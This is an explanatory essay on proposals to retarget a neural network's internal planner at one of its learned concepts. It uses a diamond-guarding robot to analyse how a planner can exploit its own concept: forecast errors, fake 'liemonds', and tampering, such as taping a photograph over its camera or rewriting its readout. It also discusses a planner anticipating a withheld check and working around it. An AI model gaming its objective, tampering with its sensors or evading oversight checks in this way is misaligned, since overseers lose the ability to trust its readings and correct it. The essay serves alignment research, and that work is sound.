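# Whether a model's own planner would exploit its own internal concepts

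## Pointing a model's search at one of its own concepts

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. In most current methods, people or other programs rate the system's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Some researchers would rather work on the system's internals. A large neural network seems to acquire internal variables that track features of the world, and one of these might track what people want the system to pursue, such as the user's intention. If the network also contains a process that compares possible actions and picks the best, engineers could connect the two so that the system plans toward its own concept of the user's intention. Whether this would work depends largely on whether a concept that describes ordinary situations well keeps its meaning when a planner searches hard for situations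 that score high on it.

### A robot, a room and a diamond

Suppose a robot with a camera and an arm works in a room where a diamond sits on a stand. Engineers have trained a neural network on many hours of video and recorded arm movements from the room to predict what the camera will show next. Each camera image holds millions of numbers, most of them of no interest, so a part of the network called the encoder compresses the image into a much shorter list, the *latent state*. Another part, the *world model*, takes a latent state and a proposed arm movement and predicts the next latent state.

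The network was never told about diamonds, but keeping track of the diamond helps it predict the video. A diamond that was on the stand a second ago is nearly always still there, and when the gripper closes on it and rises, the diamond rises too. The latent state may therefore contain a variable, or some combination of variables, that is high when the diamond is in the room and low when it is gone. A *concept* here is just an internal variable that tracks a feature of the world in this way. To use the concept, people need a *readout*, a function that takes a latent state and returns how strongly the concept applies to it, such as 0.98 with the diamond on the stand and 0.03 after a thief has left with it. One simple way to build a readout is to collect latent states from rooms with and without the diamond and fit a formula that separates them. The methods for building readouts come from interpretability,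 the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

To act, the robot needs a *planner*, also called a search. The planner proposes sequences of arm movements, runs each through the world model and scores the state that the model predicts at the end. If z is the current latent state, f(z, p) the latent state that the world model predicts after plan p, and c the readout for the diamond, then a planner aimed at the diamond looks for the plan p that maximizes c(f(z, p)). Its *search budget* is the number of candidate plans it tries, or the number of rounds it spends improving them. The planner scores predicted latent states, not the actual room, so any connection between its scores and a real diamond depends on the world model and the readout.

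The same planner would serve a different purpose if engineers replaced c with another scoring function, such as one that measures how close the gripper is to the door. Changing a model's internals so that its existing search pursues a concept people have chosen is called *retargeting*. This is easy in the robot because engineers wrote the planner and know where the scoring function is. In a large network that learned everything from data, any planner would also be learned, so someone would have to find it before retargeting it.

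### "Just Retarget the Search"

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed the idea in August 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He had noticed that researchers would outline an elaborate alignment scheme and then add that it would work much better with good interpretability tools. He argued that with tools that good, one could skip the scheme and "Just Retarget the Search". His proposal assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the network ends up with an internal concept for a suitable target. It also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search inside the network, one that can work toward many different goals. For the second assumption, he relies on *Risks From Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper which argues that training, itself a search over possible networks, can produce a network that runs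 its own search.

Given both assumptions, the procedure has three steps:

1. Find the internal concept that matches the chosen target. Wentworth's candidates are human values, what the user intends, the imitation of humans, and corrigibility (roughly, a disposition to accept correction from people).
2. Find the internal search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it pursues that concept.

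Wentworth expects that finding the concept will be more like writing the target in the network's own vocabulary than picking an entry from a list. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to write this way than "human values". Engineers would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is still half-formed, so that a misaligned system does not appear before they make the edit. The comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* discuss another problem. A competent problem-solver breaks a task into smaller tasks and searches for a solution to each, so hard-wiring every search to "what the user intends" would cripple it. Wentworth replied that only the outermost search should change. The robot could still search for a way to open a cabinet, as long as the search that called for opening it was aimed at the diamond.

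He says this solves *inner alignment*, the problem of making sure that a trained system pursues the goal its designers chose. Training on examples doesn't guarantee this, since many different internal goals produce the same behaviour on the examples. He argues that retargeting does, because engineers write the goal in directly. The argument is sound if the system's behaviour runs through the search that the engineers found, but Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that the models people will care about work that way. Shah also objected that the proposal makes poor use of weak interpretability tools. In debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, a debater could benefit from knowing only that certain neurons in its opponent are active, whereas retargeting doesn't benefit until somebody has located both the concept and the search.

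Wentworth acknowledges that choosing the right target, which the field calls *outer alignment*, is as hard as before. The network's concepts may also shift as it learns more, so a target defined in terms of its old concepts may stop working. His main concern is that the method isn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, because a slightly wrong target would leave no second chance. He would want a target where a near miss still leaves a system that people can correct. The method also assumes that networks have human-like concepts and a general-purpose search. He points out that if these assumptions fail, the rival schemes would suffer too, since interpretability itself may not work without human-like concepts. He also suggests that a network without a general-purpose search may not be very dangerous, though this holds only if dangerous capability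 requires such a search.

The assumption about concepts is the subject of work on the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview with Daniel Filan, Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three parts: many different kinds of mind in our physical world will converge on roughly the same concepts; these are mostly the concepts humans use; and they come mostly from information that still matters far from its source. His standard example, repeated in *The Plan* (2025), is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion until almost nothing an observer knew is useful except the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. Any observer, human or alien, who wants to predict the gas ends up with those quantities. Something similar might explain how a baby learns the word "apple" from one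 or two examples, despite the enormous number of ways to sort images into apples and non-apples. A reader's comment on the 2025 plan objects that concepts such as love and humour depend on the makeup of the mind that has them, so an AI with a different makeup may lack them. If that is right, the hypothesis is more likely to hold for things like diamonds than for the concepts that alignment needs to target.

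Retargeting has stayed the last step of Wentworth's yearly research plans. *The Plan* (2023) and the 2025 update both propose clearing up the confusions about agency and abstraction until interpretability works and generalizes, looking through the AI's concepts for a good target, and then retargeting the search. He calls this a median plan among many possible ones. In 2023 he contrasted it with simply rewarding networks for good behaviour and fixing problems as they appear, to which he had given about a 10% chance of success. He expected networks trained that way to acquire the right concepts, but he worried that in learning to please human raters they would also learn the raters' regular, predictable mistakes.

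In the same document he explained why nobody should expect to retarget a search with existing tools. He used ROME as his test case, a technique that changes what a language model has learned by slightly adjusting its weights. Such techniques treat some easily measured piece of the network as the unit that carries a concept, but these pieces turn out to mix several meanings. Two years later he still described how networks represent the structure of their surroundings as a wide-open question. The proposal therefore describes how engineers could use tools they do not yet have. For now it is useful as a baseline because it isolates a few assumptions that people can examine one at a time.

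### Setting values by hand

Steven Byrnes reached a similar idea through his work on the safety of a hypothetical future AI that would learn roughly as he believes the human cortex does. He classes such a system under *model-based reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a numerical reward. The model-based kind also has a world model, which it uses to judge courses of action before taking them, and a learned *value function*, which estimates how good a situation or an idea is. The program chooses plans whose imagined contents have high estimated value.

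Byrnes proposes editing the value function directly. Engineers would let the system learn until its world model contained a concept of, say, human flourishing. They would find the pattern of activity that represents it and give it a very high value, perhaps setting everything else to zero. The system would then favor plans to the extent that they activated that concept. Wentworth's assumption about search holds here because the programmers build the planner themselves. The plan still depends on his assumption about concepts, and Byrnes gives an example of how that can fail. Engineers might identify the concept by noting which activity appears when a character in a video says "human flourishing", and might then assign the high value to the concept of a person saying those words.

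Byrnes has become less confident in the plan. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he lists it as one of two broad approaches to alignment, alongside designing a reward function inspired by human social instincts, and judges that both have severe issues. His main complaint about installing a desire by hand is that it clashes with continued learning. Engineers install the desire at one moment, but the system keeps learning and gains options that nobody foresaw, so it must somehow extend the old concept to cases the concept never covered. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he is "much more pessimistic" about this approach than about the one based on social instincts. He also writes that he does not know how to install a complicated goal, described in ordinary language, as the motive of a ruthlessly optimizing system. He has ideas only for targets that are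 fairly simple or concrete, that an immediate check can settle, or that concern people's feelings.

That restriction matters for the choice of target. Even modest-looking goals such as helpfulness and corrigibility seem to require that the system not manipulate people. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes points out that people's goals are unsettled and open to influence, which makes it very hard to draw a principled line between giving someone good counsel and manipulating them. By contrast, a diamond is either in the room or not, so the diamond example avoids much of the difficulty of choosing a target and leaves the problem of what happens when a planner pursues one.

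### From predicting to choosing

In both versions, the planner chooses outcomes using a concept that the network learned for prediction. The robot's network acquired a diamond variable because it helped forecast video. If the variable was wrong about some odd arrangement of the room, training penalized the mistake only when that arrangement appeared in the video and spoiled a forecast. After retargeting, the planner uses the same variable to decide which arrangement the robot will try to bring about, and it considers arrangements that no video contained. The question is whether the state that scores highest for diamonds after a long search will still usually contain a diamond.

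The *Goodhart effect*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, occurs when a measure that tracked a goal stops tracking it once somebody optimizes the measure. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2023) illustrates this with the story of a Soviet nail factory. When officials judged the factory by the number of nails it made, it produced huge quantities of thumbtacks, useless as nails. When they switched to weight, it produced big useless lumps of metal. Among factories that made ordinary nails, either measure would have been a decent guide to useful output. Once the measure became the target, the factory had a reason to make things no ordinary factory had made, and for those things the measure was no guide to usefulness. Wentworth therefore regards the effect as a failure of generalization more than of approximation. In a retargeted system, the readout corresponds to the nail count, the real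 diamond to the useful output, and the planner to the factory.

There are two main views on whether a planner would exploit a model's own concept in the same way. One is that a concept the network learned for prediction is a better target than a nail count, because prediction errors correct it. The other is that planning leads to situations where no prediction ever tested the concept.

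## Three ways a planner can go wrong with its own concept

Suppose someone has moved the diamond from its stand into the corridor, where the robot's arm can just reach it through the open door. The planner still searches for the plan that the diamond readout scores highest, but a plan can score high and still leave the room without a diamond for any of three reasons. The robot may wrongly predict where the diamond will end up. It may predict the outcome correctly while the readout classifies something else as a diamond. Or the plan may interfere with the equipment that produces the reading. All three could be described as a planner "exploiting" its concept, but they differ in who can notice them and whether learning from experience would correct them.

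### One robot, three bad plans

A *forecast error* occurs when the model wrongly predicts which state a plan leads to. Nearly all the arm movements in the robot's training video were slow. One plan the planner considers is to flick the diamond through the doorway and onto the stand. The world model has little data on objects that move so fast, and it predicts that the diamond will stop where it lands. In the real room, the diamond bounces off the stand and out of the window. The readout was not at fault, because the plan would have scored low if the world model had predicted an empty stand.

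A *classification error* occurs when the model predicts the state correctly but is wrong about whether the concept applies to it. For example, a planner might find a way to shape glass and foil into an object that looks like a diamond on camera. The world model accurately predicts this object, including its glitter, but the readout scores it as a diamond because engineers fitted the readout to rooms where only diamonds glittered that way.

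In an online discussion about alignment, one participant called such objects *liemonds*, meaning easily made fakes that an agent's objective counts as diamonds but its makers do not. The agent in that story wants as many diamonds as possible, and it considers whether to think next about simulating other superintelligent systems, making diamonds, or making liemonds. It rules out the simulation because a simulated mind might hack it, then picks liemonds because they are easier to make in large numbers. Its caution about hacking doesn't prevent this, because its own objective values a liemond as much as a diamond. Another participant replied that an agent trained only with real diamonds would have no particular reason to look for liemonds. That reply concerns how often the failure would happen and doesn't change what kind of failure it is.

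The diamond example comes from *Diamond maximizer*, an older problem on Arbital, a website that collected explanations of alignment problems. It asks for a program that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an absurdly large computer. Arbital chose diamond because physics settles what counts as diamond. Liemonds show that even a sharply defined target can have an imprecise readout.

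*Tampering* occurs when the plan changes the sensors, the encoder or the readout so that the concept reads high regardless of the state of the world. The robot could tape a photograph of the stand, with the diamond on it, in front of its own camera. If it had access to its own files, it could also rewrite the numbers that make up the readout.

The planner would not necessarily choose both of these plans. The photograph plan scores high because the world model learned to predict what the camera will show, and once the photograph is up, the camera will show a diamond. Rewriting the readout scores high only if the planner ranks plans by the reading it expects to get afterwards. If it applies its present readout to the predicted state, a plan that only changes the readout gains nothing. Formal work on "delusion boxes", imaginary devices that let an agent control what its own sensors report, studies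 when an agent would use one.

### Splitting the planner's mistake into parts

Let y be 1 if a real diamond is in the room when the plan ends, and 0 if not. Let ẑ be the latent state that the world model predicts and z, from here on, the one that the plan really reaches. With c again the readout, the planner's score is c(ẑ) and its mistake is c(ẑ) − y. Adding and subtracting c(z) splits the mistake in two:

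c(ẑ) − y = [c(ẑ) − c(z)] + [c(z) − y]

The forecast error, c(ẑ) − c(z), is the difference between the readout on the predicted state and the same readout on the real state. The classification error, c(z) − y, is the difference between the readout on the real state and the truth. The equation holds for any numbers, so it does not depend on how the network works.

Tampering causes trouble for this split. With the photograph over the lens, the latent state that the robot records is an encoding of the photograph. The readout scores it high, and the equation books the whole failure as a classification error, although the readout would have judged the real room correctly. To separate the two, let z be the state that an untouched camera and the original encoder would have recorded, and let c′ stand for the whole altered route from the room to the robot's reading. After the plan the robot reads c′(z),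 and the mistake has three parts:

c(ẑ) − y = [c(ẑ) − c′(z)] + [c′(z) − c(z)] + [c(z) − y]

The middle part measures the tampering. Calculating it requires c(z), and therefore a frozen copy of the original camera, encoder and readout that the plan could not reach. If the plan tampers with nothing, c′ equals c, so the middle part is zero and the equation reduces to the shorter one.

Some invented numbers show how the parts behave:

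| Plan | Planner's score, c(ẑ) | Robot's reading afterwards, c′(z) | Frozen copy's reading, c(z) | Truth, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the diamond in slowly | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Flick the diamond onto the stand | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Build a liemond | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Tape a photograph over the lens | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0 |

The planner chooses using only the scores in the first column of numbers, which rank the one plan that works last. The flick's mistake of 0.98 consists of 0.94 forecast error and 0.04 classification error. The liemond's mistake consists of 0.01 forecast error and 0.98 classification error. The photograph's mistake of 0.97 consists of −0.01 forecast error, 0.95 tampering and 0.03 classification error.

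The parts can be positive or negative, so they can also cancel. Suppose the robot tosses the diamond gently and the world model predicts that it will land on the stand, an outcome the readout scores at 0.97. The diamond instead rolls behind the stand, out of the camera's view, and the readout scores this actual outcome at 0.05. The diamond is still in the room, so y is 1. The forecast error is 0.92 and the classification error is −0.95, so the planner's score is only 0.03 below the truth. Somebody who checked only that score against the truth would conclude that both the world model and the readout were working.

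Recent work on planning in latent world models uses similar splits. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves a bound on the error in a predicted reward, where a learned reward model serves as the readout. One part of the bound comes from feeding the reward model imagined states instead of true ones, and the other is the reward model's own error. Over a whole plan, small one-step errors in the predicted states can add up in proportion to the square of the number of steps, while the reward model's own errors add up only in proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes a single limit on the reward model's error that holds for every state, which for the diamond robot would amount to assuming that no liemonds exist.

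A lemma in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) limits how much forecast error can change a planner's score. The planner scores a plan by the squared distance between the final latent state and a goal state, divided by the number of entries d. If no latent state is longer than R, and the predicted final state lies a distance e from the real one, then the scores for the two states differ by at most 4Re/d. This is because the difference between the two squared distances is the dot product of two vectors, one of length e and the other of length at most 4R. So when the forecast is accurate, the planner's score is close to the one the real state would give. The lemma doesn't address whether the goal state represents what people wanted.

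A predicted state can be far from the true one without causing much forecast error, because forecast error counts only the differences that the readout responds to. If the world model gets the colour of the wall wrong, ẑ may lie far from z while c(ẑ) and c(z) agree. *VPFlow* (2026) reports something like this for a planner guided by a value function, which here estimates how close a state is to the goal. One version of its world model learns to predict states that have the right value, without having to match the encoder's output. Over 16 predicted steps, this version strayed further from the true latent states than a version trained to match them, but its values were closer to the true values, and it reached goals that it would have seemed likely to miss. An engineer who wants to know how much forecast error could harm a retargeted planner should therefore measure it through the readout.

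Some errors also leave the planner's choices unchanged. If the readout scored every state 0.2 too low, the planner would rank its plans just as before. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) makes the general point that ordinary training rewards a model for matching the futures that happened, whereas a planner needs to compare several possible futures correctly. For each plan, the study distinguishes the predicted latent state, the latent state that the encoder produces from what really happened, and the physical outcome, such as the position and angle of a block that a robot pushed. The researchers score the physical outcomes afterwards and don't use those scores to train the model or guide the planner. The scores serve as y, and without them the researchers could detect forecast errors but not classification errors.

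### Who can notice, and what learning can repair

After the robot carries out a plan, it can compare the score the planner gave the plan, c(ẑ), with the reading it now gets, c′(z). The difference is the first of the equation's three parts, and the robot has no access to the other two.

After the flick, the reading is 0.04 instead of the expected 0.98. This failure also gives the model a training example that needs no labels. World models of this kind learn by reducing the distance between the latent state they predict and the one the encoder produces from the next observation, so the unpredicted bounce is the kind of data that improves the forecast of the next flick. But the robot has to carry out the plan to learn from it, and by then the diamond has gone out of the window, so the lesson may come too late when a failed plan can't be undone.

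With the liemond, the robot predicted a readout of 0.99 and got 0.98. That comparison would not change the readout, and more experience of building liemonds would only improve the forecasts about them. Suppose the robot later drops one and it shatters. The world model may then learn to predict that objects made from foil and glass break, and the latent state may come to distinguish them from diamonds. But whether an object that shatters should still count toward the goal depends on what people meant. Correcting the readout therefore requires information about y, which comparing forecasts with readings cannot provide.

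A commenter on *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, a proposal for catching plans that exploit loopholes, argued that no structural difference separates a clever, unexpected solution from one that games the specification, and that people call a solution clever when they like the result. The proposal's author replied that the difference is whether the plan exploits a gap between the stated goal and the actual goal, and that detecting this takes information about the actual goal. Both positions imply that a planner with only its own readout to go by cannot tell a liemond from an ingenious way of obtaining a diamond.

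The proposal supplies the missing information by describing the goal in several ways and withholding some of the descriptions from the planner. For example, the planner might be told only to have hot coffee on the user's desk in five minutes, while a separate check covers whether the building's water and energy use stayed normal and whether there were any loud noises. A plan that passes a test it was never optimized to pass is less likely to be gaming the goal. For the diamond, the withheld test could be the object's weight or whether it scratches glass. The author acknowledges that this fails if the planner can work out that a check is coming, because the planner would then treat the check as another obstacle to get around.

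Tampering is even harder to repair from the inside. With the photograph in place, the robot's readout is 0.98, slightly above forecast, so there is no shortfall to learn from. Further training may make things worse. A still photograph is very easy to predict, so prediction errors will shrink, and the model will take in hours of video in which the diamond never moves. The robot may have a record of taping something over its lens, and a system that reasoned about that record could infer that its readings were worthless, but it could not tell this from the readings alone. An untouched second camera, feeding the original encoder and readout, would give 0.03 at once. It would not help with the liemond, because the frozen copy and the robot agree on it.

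### The published kinds of Goodhart effect

Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) separates four kinds of Goodhart effect. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives them simple formal models, in which a regulator wants to increase a goal G but can only act on a measure M. For the robot, G is y and M is c(ẑ), the quantity the planner optimizes. This measure can depart from the truth because the forecast ẑ is wrong or because the readout c is. The taxonomy sorts failures by why a measure and a goal diverge, but it doesn't distinguish errors in the forecast from errors in the readout.

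*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest kind. If M equals G plus random noise, then choosing the highest M tends to choose high noise as well as high G. Height helps in basketball, but a random person seven feet tall is probably a worse player than the best player, who in Garrabrant's example is 6′3″. He includes the *optimizer's curse* in this category, in which the option with the highest estimated value turns out, on average, worse than its estimate. In the robot, the noise could be in the world model or in the readout. Noise in the world model's forecasts leads to outcomes that fall short of the estimates, but noise in the readout doesn't show up at all, so the two failures differ in how easily they can be fixed.

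*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimizing the measure leads to situations unlike those in which people saw it track the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In the first, the learned relationship was only an approximation, good enough in the range people had observed, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In the second, the relationship itself changes, as when the wind blows harder than an instrument was built to measure. The flick is a clear case of the first, since a model of slow movements fails at high speed. The distinction is less clear for concepts than for wind gauges, and the liemond could fit either version. One could say that the readout left out hardness and weight because they never mattered in the training rooms, or that a room containing a maker of fakes is a different regime from a room without one.

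*Causal* Goodhart comes closest to tampering. The regulator's actions change how the measure relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call one variety metric manipulation and give the example of a teacher who changes students' test scores without improving their learning. Rewriting the readout fits this directly. The photograph fits less neatly, because it changes something that feeds into the readout and not the readout itself. In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, because most AI systems did not act in environments where it could arise. A robot that can reach its own camera acts in such an environment. He also offers a test that works well here, which is that the causal kind disappears if one only selects situations where the measure is high, without acting to raise it. Someone who searched old video of the room for the frame with the highest diamond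 reading would have no reason to expect a taped photograph, but a planner that can do the taping might well produce one.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, such as a basketball hopeful who lies about his height. It is doubtful that the planner counts as such an agent. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this category is too broad, and that it depends on who the agents are while the other categories rest on statistics. The robot illustrates the second objection, since its failures are adversarial if the planner is treated as a separate agent, but not if it is treated as part of a machine that the engineers run.

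Manheim and Garrabrant's "cobra effects" describe the arrangement better. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. In these cases the regulator adds its measure M to the agent's original goal, and the agent then does the optimizing. Retargeting goes further and replaces the search's previous goal with the measure. The cobra breeders still wanted money and didn't care how many cobras were alive, but a retargeted planner can build a liemond without any rival goal, because the readout scores it highest.

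## The argument that prediction keeps concepts true to the world

Hours of video kept correcting the robot's diamond variable, but nothing in the Soviet factory corrected the nail count. Some researchers expect a concept corrected by video in this way to hold up much better under a planner's search. Their argument has three steps, and each rests on a premise.

1. Wrong concepts cause wrong predictions. If the diamond variable reads high when the diamond is gone, the network will forecast a glint that the camera doesn't record, and training will adjust the network to shrink the error. The premise is that the mistake affects something the network has to predict.
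2. The planner uses the same concepts for every task. A robot that confuses diamonds with glass will also fail at drilling, sorting parcels and valuing jewels, so a robot that does many things well must have good concepts. The premise is that its tasks depend on the differences the concept gets wrong.
3. The environment holds many traces of the same fact. A diamond glitters, casts a shadow, weighs on the gripper and scratches glass. A concept that summarizes all these traces is hard to get wrong in one place only. The premise is that the network draws on many traces and that they don't all mislead it together.

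If all three steps hold, a state that scores high on the model's diamond concept will usually contain a diamond, even when a planner searched for high scores.

Much of this reasoning appears in the discussion of *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that attacks the natural abstraction hypothesis. A defender of the hypothesis replied that a system has to use the natural concepts to reason correctly without a lot of computation. Reasoning about the world at the lowest level is correct but takes a lot of computation, and if a system uses a concept that doesn't match the world, "predictions will be wrong, actions will be suboptimal". Another participant thought the theory depends mostly on redundant information in the environment, and much less on the idea that minds converge. This is the same idea as Wentworth's "information at a distance", which he discussed with Filan.

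### Where there was no data

Training averages the penalty over all the frames in the training video. If a fraction ε of the frames shows an odd arrangement of the room, and misjudging it adds at most B to the penalty on each of those frames, the misjudgment adds at most εB to the average. The pressure to get an arrangement right is therefore tiny if it appears in one frame in a million, and zero if it never appears. A variable that tracks the diamond and one that tracks diamond-like glitter get the same penalty if only diamonds glittered that way in that video.

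The discussion under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (June 2024) takes this problem to an extreme with a toy example of an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields and could predict people perfectly without ever using the concept of a person. One participant asked what would happen if engineers trained it to match the judgments of a wise philosopher. It might learn to track his beliefs, or the sound waves in one region of the room, or the contents of a computer's memory where his works are stored. While the philosopher is there, all of these give the same answers. Once he leaves, the region of air still exists, and the AI could go on optimizing some function of it that has nothing to do with moral philosophy. It would not be penalized, because there would no longer be a right answer to compare with.

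Another participant objected that engineers already guard against this by holding back some of the data and testing the model on it. The reply was that the held-back data normally come from the same source and contain the same coincidences. For the robot, they would be more video of the same room. Sometimes the data that would expose the error never exist, such as a person's verdict on a plan that nobody showed him. Gathering data from the states a planner actually visits would widen the coverage, at least for forecast errors.

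The objector had a better point about which concept training favours when several fit the data equally well. Training on large amounts of English strongly encourages a model to connect its internal concepts to English, and a preference for simple solutions should push those concepts toward the ones English speakers use. The other side accepted that the result depends on such preferences, and described the natural abstraction hypothesis as a possible constraint on them. So besides the penalty for wrong predictions, the argument requires that simple concepts extend correctly to new cases. That is plausible when the alternative is a simulation of quantum fields, but less plausible when the alternative is a close rival. For a network that only sees camera images, "glitters like a diamond" may well be simpler to represent than "is a diamond".

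### One concept for many tasks

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that goals shape concepts, using an imaginary game on a grid of six by six pixels. A program moves a cursor and flips pixels between black and white. One program earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. If it must also be short, it will probably acquire the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". A second program earns points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the middle, so it acquires "rim" and "middle". The two programs divide the grid differently even though they work under the same constraints. By the same reasoning, a robot that only carries and displays diamonds doesn't need to distinguish a diamond from a good copy.

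The defender answered that the hypothesis concerns systems with general-purpose abilities. A narrow system uses only some of the natural concepts, and its senses and goals influence which ones. As a system becomes more capable it needs more of them, much as people came to use infrared and radio although they can't see either. This is a good reply, since alignment researchers mostly worry about systems that can do many things. A robot that also cuts glass and values jewels would have to tell diamonds from copies. Another commenter pointed out that if both programs played on the same board, each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves.

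Even for a very general robot, the argument has a weakness. In all its earlier tasks, the robot used the diamond concept to describe situations on the way to some other goal. A robot that sorts parcels handles whatever they contain and has no reason to build fake diamonds. A good record on a thousand tasks shows only that the concept is accurate in the situations those tasks lead to. Once engineers make the concept itself the goal, its rare errors matter much more, particularly if the planner has a large search budget.

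### Many traces of one diamond

Redundancy can make a concept much more reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that a concept follows the majority of nine traces, each of which misleads the network 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the concept is wrong a little less than once in a thousand cases, because at least five traces must mislead at once. But if a single cause can make five traces mislead together, the concept is wrong every time that cause is present.

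A copy made of foil and glass could have the outline, colour, shadow and glitter of a diamond. In the training rooms, only diamonds had all four, so these traces looked like separate pieces of evidence. But they all depend on the object's surface, so a planner that can shape surfaces can produce them together. Weight and hardness would distinguish the copy from a diamond only if the network has sensors that register them and a reason to connect them with diamonds.

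Redundancy still makes a diamond harder to fake, because the planner has more traces to imitate. An object that passes for a diamond in weight, hardness and refraction is very likely a diamond, perhaps one grown in a laboratory. A planner choosing between building a near-perfect copy and fetching the real stone in the corridor would probably fetch the stone, because that is easier. But this protection depends on the readout using all those traces, and a readout fitted to the training rooms may rely on glitter alone.

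### Labels that training does not correct

The penalty for wrong predictions acts on the network's own variables, not on the names people give them. A disagreement in the same 2024 discussion illustrates this. One participant thought recent experiments had nearly settled the question of whether models have human-like concepts. Anthropic had used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activity into many separate features, on a middle layer of its Claude Sonnet model, and OpenAI had used them on GPT-4. Most of the features looked like familiar human concepts, and one for the Golden Gate Bridge had links to Alcatraz, San Francisco and other bridges.

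The OpenAI paper's first author replied that people were heavily overrating how explainable such features are. Researchers tend to name a feature after the inputs that activate it most strongly, and less often check whether other inputs that fit the name activate it too. His team had found a neuron in GPT-2, an older and smaller model, that seemed to respond to the word "stop" but was inactive for most occurrences of it. It turned out to respond to phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop". He added that even 16 million features captured only a small part of what GPT-4 computes, equivalent by one measure to about 10% of the computation used to train it.

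The neuron was well grounded, since it tracked a real pattern in text that presumably helped the model predict the next word. The researchers' first label for it was wrong, and training the model to predict better would not have corrected the label. In the same way, training could tie one of the robot's variables firmly to sparkling objects on stands while engineers believed it stood for diamonds. Careful engineers can catch such mistakes by testing a label in both directions, and Wentworth's proposal assumes much better tools than those of 2024. Even so, a variable can be well grounded without being the one the engineers meant to find.

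### Cases that no observation settles

Suppose the planner proposes to make a glass stone with a thick coating of real diamond. The robot may have handled thousands of coated stones and may be able to forecast exactly how much each one weighs and how it glitters and breaks. But it doesn't forecast whether a coated stone should count as "a diamond in the room". The training error doesn't involve the readout, so one readout could score the coated stone at 0.95 and another at 0.05 without changing the error. The same applies to a variable inside the latent state, provided that other variables record what the stone is made of. More video can fill a gap in the data, but it doesn't solve this problem.

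A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* gave the example of a couple who had a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment. A priest might say they were never married, while someone else says they were. The priest and the other person can agree about the wedding, the shared house and the court papers, and predict the same behaviour from everyone involved. They differ only over what counts as a marriage.

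Engineers can stipulate what counts as a diamond, for instance by requiring that 90% of the stone's mass be carbon in a diamond lattice. Human welfare has no comparable formula. If a plan would keep people calm and satisfied with a drug that dulls their interest in everything they used to care about, a good world model could predict their moods, their work and their answers to questionnaires, but those predictions would not establish whether they were faring well.

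The best reply is that people's judgments are observable too. A model trained on human conversation has to predict what people will call a diamond, a marriage or a good life, so it also learns something about borderline cases. One participant in the 2024 discussion argued that an AI told to improve a company "in a way that we would accept" could accurately predict whether a person would count something as the company. Another answered that this works as long as there is an actual person to predict. When nobody is available to judge, the model has to predict what a person would have said, and its prediction depends on how it extends its concept of a person.

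A third participant doubted that there is always a verdict to predict. He compared people to a thermostat, which might be said to want its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at the set temperature. In normal operation the three descriptions agree, so nothing about the thermostat determines which is correct. His critic replied that people are different, because some situations plainly satisfy a person's goals and others plainly violate them. That seems right for the plain cases, where predicted verdicts are probably a good guide. In borderline cases people disagree or have never thought about the question, and a predictor can only reflect that. How much this matters depends on how often the highest-scoring plans are borderline. One commenter also suspected that something an AI counted as human by its own strange standard might still have what he cares about in people.

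### Yudkowsky and Wentworth on shared concepts

In his 2024 post, Wentworth tried to identify the belief that best explains why Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is so much more pessimistic than Wentworth is. He guessed that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky had written that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". Wentworth gave a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is right about this. If so, he thought a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable, because a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's internal language would be very long, engineers would have to get it almost exactly right, and a powerful optimizer would find the places where it failed.

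Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was more graded than the 2022 list. He expects some overlap with human concepts for the purely predictive aspects of the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects more mismatch for concepts that concern actions and what one can do with things, and the most for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the internals of the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". Easiness isn't a property of the environment, and an AI might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. He counts corrigibility and human values as heavily reflective.

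The robot would have concepts of all three kinds. "Diamond" is similar to "electron". "Within reach" concerns action, and prediction can keep it accurate, but only for the length of the robot's own arm. A target such as "the owner is happy with where the diamond is" would depend on the owner's mind, and the robot has no similar mind of its own from which to work it out.

Other participants questioned whether this rules out learning such concepts by prediction. Human values depend on what goes on inside people, but so does nearly everything people do, so anyone who predicts people needs to represent it. One participant expects an efficient model of people to include their values as fairly explicit variables. He compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a mathematics problem, which is easier if you know the right answer. A critic replied that the goals people pursue often differ from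 the values they profess. The first participant thought a good predictor would represent both. That seems fair, but engineers would then have to choose which of the two to use.

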